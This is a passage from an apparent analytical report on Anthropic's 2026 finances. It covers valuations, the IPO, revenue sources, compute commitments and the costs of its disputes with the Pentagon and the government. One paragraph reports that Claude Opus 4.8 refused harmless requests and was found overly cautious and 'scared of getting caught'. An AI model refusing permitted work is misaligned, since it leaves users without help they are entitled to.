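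The same limit appears in Anthropic's October filing to investors. Mowshowitz read it as saying that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. He also found that the core of its business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. In November Amodei asked Congress for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit would stop every lab, including his own, from completing the process that Anthropic had told investors it needed to compete. His request is consistent with a sincere belief in the limit and a view that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but also with an expectation that the law would not pass.

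## How did Anthropic remain the most valuable startup through these fights?

Anthropic's value rose through the disputes mainly because businesses kept buying more of Claude. Its sales grew about as fast before the Pentagon dispute as after it, so they are little evidence that the company's stance created its lead. The stance may still have helped in ways that sales figures don't show. In February, Hegseth announced a ban on doing business with military contractors that could have ruined the company if the courts had let it stand.

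### The private valuations

Anthropic's private valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, passing OpenAI, which had closed a record funding round at $852 billion in March. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May, including $5 billion from Amazon (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*).

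A private company's valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. If the $965 billion includes the new cash, as such figures usually do, the investors bought just under 7% of Anthropic. The valuation applies the same price per share to the other 93%, although nobody was buying it. People who thought the price too high could stay away, but they had no easy way to bet against it. The figure therefore reflects what a fairly small group of keen buyers would pay.

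Nolan reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, grew from $10 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. The February valuation was 38 times the end-of-2025 run rate, while the May valuation was about 21 times the May run rate. Sales had presumably grown somewhat by February, so the real drop was smaller. Even so, investors were probably paying less for each dollar of revenue after the Pentagon dispute than before it, which is not what we would expect if they had begun to pay extra for the company's principles. But the ratio of valuation to revenue tends to fall as a company grows, so investors could still have paid a modest premium.

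The buyers were also betting on enormous growth, so they had little reason to care about one military contract. PitchBook (2026) calculated that to justify the $965 billion price, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least seven times its run rate in May. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook put the margin at about 44% in the second quarter and thought that a fall below 35% would cut the company's fair value by at least 70%.

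### The public offering

On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft of its share prospectus. The government's order against Fable came 11 days later. The company published the full filing on 26 October and eventually priced its shares at $83, above the expected range, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, as *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) noted.

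Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offering price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), as American share indexes hit seven-month lows. In the following week the shares briefly fell below the offering price, to as low as $73.85. By 30 November they had recovered to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

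The table lists the valuations in order. The figure for the end of the first trading week comes from Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026), and the one for 3 December comes from ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Company | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | $380 billion | Private funding round |
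| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | Private funding round |
| 28 May | Anthropic | $965 billion | Private funding round |
| 18 November | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Offer price of $83 a share |
| 20 November | Anthropic | $1.6 trillion | Market price |
| 3 December | Anthropic | Nearly $2.2 trillion | Market price of about $122 a share |
| 4 December | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Reported target for a private valuation |

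The December figure and the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price both imply about 18 billion shares, so Bhuiyan's estimate of $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading was probably too low. With the larger share count, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion even at its lowest share price, still more than in May.

Anthropic was the first standalone AI lab to list its shares. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). The title of most valuable startup has therefore probably passed to OpenAI by default. But investors in December valued Anthropic well above even OpenAI's target, so the odd combination Axios noticed in July continued after the listing.

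### Where the money came from

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times the previous year's total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It took in $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, an increase of 1,300%. About $13.1 billion of that, or 80%, came from business customers who pay based on usage.

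Much of the use is programming. Nolan listed the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, among the main reasons for the company's growth that spring. Coding suits this way of charging well because a tool that spends an hour reading, writing and testing software produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question, and the customer pays for all of it.

Much of the revenue also came from very few customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026), citing Reuters' report on the leaked prospectus, says that two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each supplied 12% in 2025. That is about $550 million each. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding assistants that offer Claude alongside models from OpenAI and Google. If they were right, Anthropic's two largest customers let their users choose between Claude and its competitors. These customers would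 have had no reason to favour Claude for Anthropic's politics, and their users could switch as soon as another model wrote better code.

It is hard to measure how much of the growth came from model quality. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released on the day of the May funding round, beat its predecessor on several tests of programming and long tasks. But the testing company Andon Labs found it worse on some business tasks and called it more cautious and "scared of getting caught". Some users complained that it refused harmless requests. Customers evidently put up with these faults, since most could leave at short notice and sales kept climbing.

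Anthropic's biggest difficulty that spring was finding enough computers. It told Fortune that the growth in demand had stretched its systems, particularly at busy times. It dealt with this through a series of very large contracts:

- Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it at once. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital, an investment firm.
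- In the same month Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity on Google's chips, which Broadcom helps to design and supplies.
- Anthropic also agreed to rent computers from xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

The last deal suggests that Anthropic was not entirely "isolated." Elon Musk's lab competes with Anthropic but still agreed to take about $15 billion a year from it. Amazon and Google also sell their own models, but both stood to gain from Claude's success because they had invested in Anthropic and rented it computing capacity.

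Anthropic's revenue grew, but it still had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. Comparisons with OpenAI's revenue are also uncertain. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic can count either the customer's whole payment or only what it keeps after the reseller's share. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* noted that Anthropic appeared to count some of these sales in full while its peers used the smaller figure, which would make Anthropic look bigger by comparison.

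### What the Pentagon dispute could have cost

The Pentagon contract Anthropic lost was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2.2% of its actual 2025 revenue and 1.1% of its $9 billion run rate at the end of that year. By July, Weiss Ratings put the run rate at more than $65 billion, about seven times as much, so the same sum was only 0.15% of it.

Anthropic said in its prospectus that all its contracts with government agencies together bring in less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out some sales that depended on the military, such as a contractor's use of Claude on a Pentagon project. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still bars such sales.

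Hegseth's post of 27 February was a much worse threat because it barred every military contractor from *any* commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all military contractors, and Kahn reports that by October Anthropic had promised these four at least $389.9 billion for computing. If the ban had taken effect as written, Amazon and Google could not have rented Anthropic the machines that run Claude or invested in the company. Anthropic could survive losing a customer worth 1% of its revenue, but it could not have stayed in business for long without computers.

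The potential loss of sales was a smaller danger, but it still far exceeded the value of the contract. If, hypothetically, customers who accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's business usage had also held Pentagon contracts and had left to protect them, Anthropic would have lost about $1.3 billion in six months at the sales of the first half of 2026, compared with $50 million from the Pentagon. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so if the investors' guess about Copilot is right, the ban would have covered a customer that supplied 12% of revenue.

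Some of this harm began before the 26 March injunction blocked the wider ban. Anthropic's large agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom followed in April. Those companies might have signed even without the injunction, assuming that such a broad ban could not last. But lawyers at a company with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts would surely have found a deal easier to approve after the injunction.

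In April the D.C. Circuit called the financial harm contained. Given Anthropic's sales since then, that was a fair description of the narrower exclusion before the court, but it would have been a very poor description of the one in Hegseth's post. The dispute cost Anthropic little partly because of the litigation, so its low cost doesn't show that refusing the Pentagon was always going to be cheap.

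Anthropic's warnings to investors about the dispute are weak evidence of actual damage. They mention possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over any they omit. SpaceX warned in its own filing that a worse relationship with government agencies could hurt its business, even though it was on good terms with the Pentagon.

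### What the June shutdown cost

The June order cost Anthropic little in immediate sales. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came, and Anthropic kept selling its older models while the export controls were in force. The 18 days of controls fell within the second quarter, which was the company's fastest-growing quarter of the year so far.

The threat to later sales worried people more. Four days after the order, Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government could shut down the company's product. The May valuation predates both that order and the July letter, so it cannot show how investors judged them.

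The buyers in November did know about both. Anthropic had described the shutdown in its prospectus and warned that the government could do something similar again. The offer price was still 55% above the May valuation. Over roughly the same period, annualized revenue rose 45%, from $47 billion to $68 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Investors were paying slightly more for each dollar of revenue than in May, after two further disputes, though part of the rise in valuation was cash from the offering. A large discount for political risk should have been visible in that comparison, and there is no sign of one. A small discount could easily be hidden by swings in the share price, which rose 65% between its low in late November and 3 December while Anthropic's disputes with the government barely changed.

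### Because of its stance, or despite it?

Anthropic's rising valuation doesn't show whether the company prospered because of its stance or despite it. Settling that requires other evidence of whether it would have been worth less or more if it had signed the Pentagon's contract and kept quieter about regulation.

The timing of Anthropic's growth is the best available test of whether the disputes affected its sales. Revenue multiplied by 12 in 2025, before any of the disputes except the argument with Sacks. It was 14 times the previous year's level in the first half of 2026 and 12 times in the third quarter. If the refusal in February had brought in or driven away a great many customers, those multiples should have changed more than they did. Such a pace is harder to keep up as a company grows, so something must have kept pushing sales up in 2026, but the obvious candidates are better models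 and more computers to run them on.

OpenAI offers a rough comparison, since it accepted the Pentagon's terms and signed the July letter. In December it was seeking a valuation 47% above its March valuation. By then, Anthropic's market value was more than double its May valuation. The gap is consistent with the view that Anthropic's stance helped. But the two companies differed in many other ways, OpenAI's figure is a target rather than a price anyone has paid, and OpenAI's shares had not yet been exposed to the price swings of a public market.

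**New users.** Nolan reported a surge in consumer users between February and May, but gave no figure and did not connect the surge with the Pentagon dispute. The dispute could have caused it, since the timing fits and people who admired the refusal could easily have shown it by downloading Claude. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which also ran in February, could have contributed too.

Even a very large effect on consumers would explain only a small part of the growth. About $3.2 billion of revenue in the first half of the year came from sources other than business usage fees, including individual subscriptions. If the dispute had doubled this revenue to reach that total, a generous assumption, it would have added $1.6 billion, or a tenth of the company's revenue. The indirect effect could have been larger, because people who like a tool at home often ask for it at work.

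Attracting and keeping staff is the most plausible way Anthropic's stance could have helped the business a great deal, and one of the hardest to check. The open letter that Google and OpenAI employees signed in February showed that Anthropic had admirers at both companies, but signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. Better evidence would be how many researchers moved in each direction before and after February. If the stance brought Anthropic even a few exceptional people, or persuaded its own to stay, the benefit could have been worth far more than the Pentagon's contract. It would appear in the sales figures only months later, after those people had helped build better models.

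Business customers such as banks and hospitals might reasonably prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. They would care mostly about whether Claude leaks data, makes things up or does something reckless, and less about how the military may use it. Caution most clearly coincided with commercial success when Anthropic held back Mythos. Nolan counted the limited preview among the sources of the company's momentum, and by restricting the model Anthropic signaled to large companies that it was powerful enough to need restricting. Investors were presumably more impressed by what Mythos could do than by the rules for using it.

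Restrictions and cost also drove some use away. Microsoft told its employees to avoid Fable, and cheap Chinese models spread among American companies. The June shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to keep a second supplier. Customers seem to have moved only part of their work in most of these cases, and none of these cases shows that anyone left because Anthropic had opposed the Pentagon or declined to sign a letter.

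The shortage of computers makes it harder to judge how Anthropic's stance affected its growth. A company that cannot serve everyone who wants its product may gain little revenue by attracting more customers, and may lose none when a customer leaves, because another takes up the capacity. In spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue depended partly on how many computers it could rent, so its growth would have looked much the same whether its stance had attracted customers or put some off.

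The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Axios and The Next Web made. Anthropic could withstand its disputes because its business was growing so quickly, and the disputes did not noticeably slow that growth. They may have brought it some users and staff, but there is no good evidence that they explain its lead.

### The third quarter

The results for July to September are the first to cover a period after the June order and the July letter. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 47%, or about $5.5 billion, over the previous quarter, after growing by about 144%, or nearly $7 billion, in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss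 was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares.

The summer's disputes may have caused some of the slowdown. Customers who had lost Fable overnight could have hesitated before building new products on it, and Mowshowitz gave the data retention rule as one cause of the slower growth. But Moonshot also released Kimi K3 that quarter, which gave customers a cheap alternative, and no company could have kept growing by 144% a quarter for long. Four more quarters at that rate would have taken Anthropic's quarterly revenue above $400 billion. Total revenue doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Figures by country would be a better test, because if the shutdown had frightened foreign customers in particular, sales should have slowed more outside the United States than inside it.

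The operating loss has even less to do with the disputes. Anthropic blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which a company signs when demand exceeds its capacity. Anthropic filed these results on 2 November, before the offering, so investors had them when they paid more than the expected range.

The most worrying figure is the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The total was at least $518 billion in the version of the prospectus that leaked around the start of October, and at that point Anthropic could not cancel 80% of it. At the third quarter's pace, $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue. Customers have committed to far less. Kahn reported that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, and it has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over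 several years.

These commitments would make another dispute more expensive than the ones in 2026. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so the Pentagon's $100 million a year equaled roughly 13 hours of sales. If the government ordered it to withdraw every Claude model for 18 days, it would lose more than $3 billion in sales at that rate while still owing its suppliers for most of the idle machines. The timing might also be worse than in June, when the order covered two models that had barely gone on sale and Anthropic had more customers waiting than it could serve.
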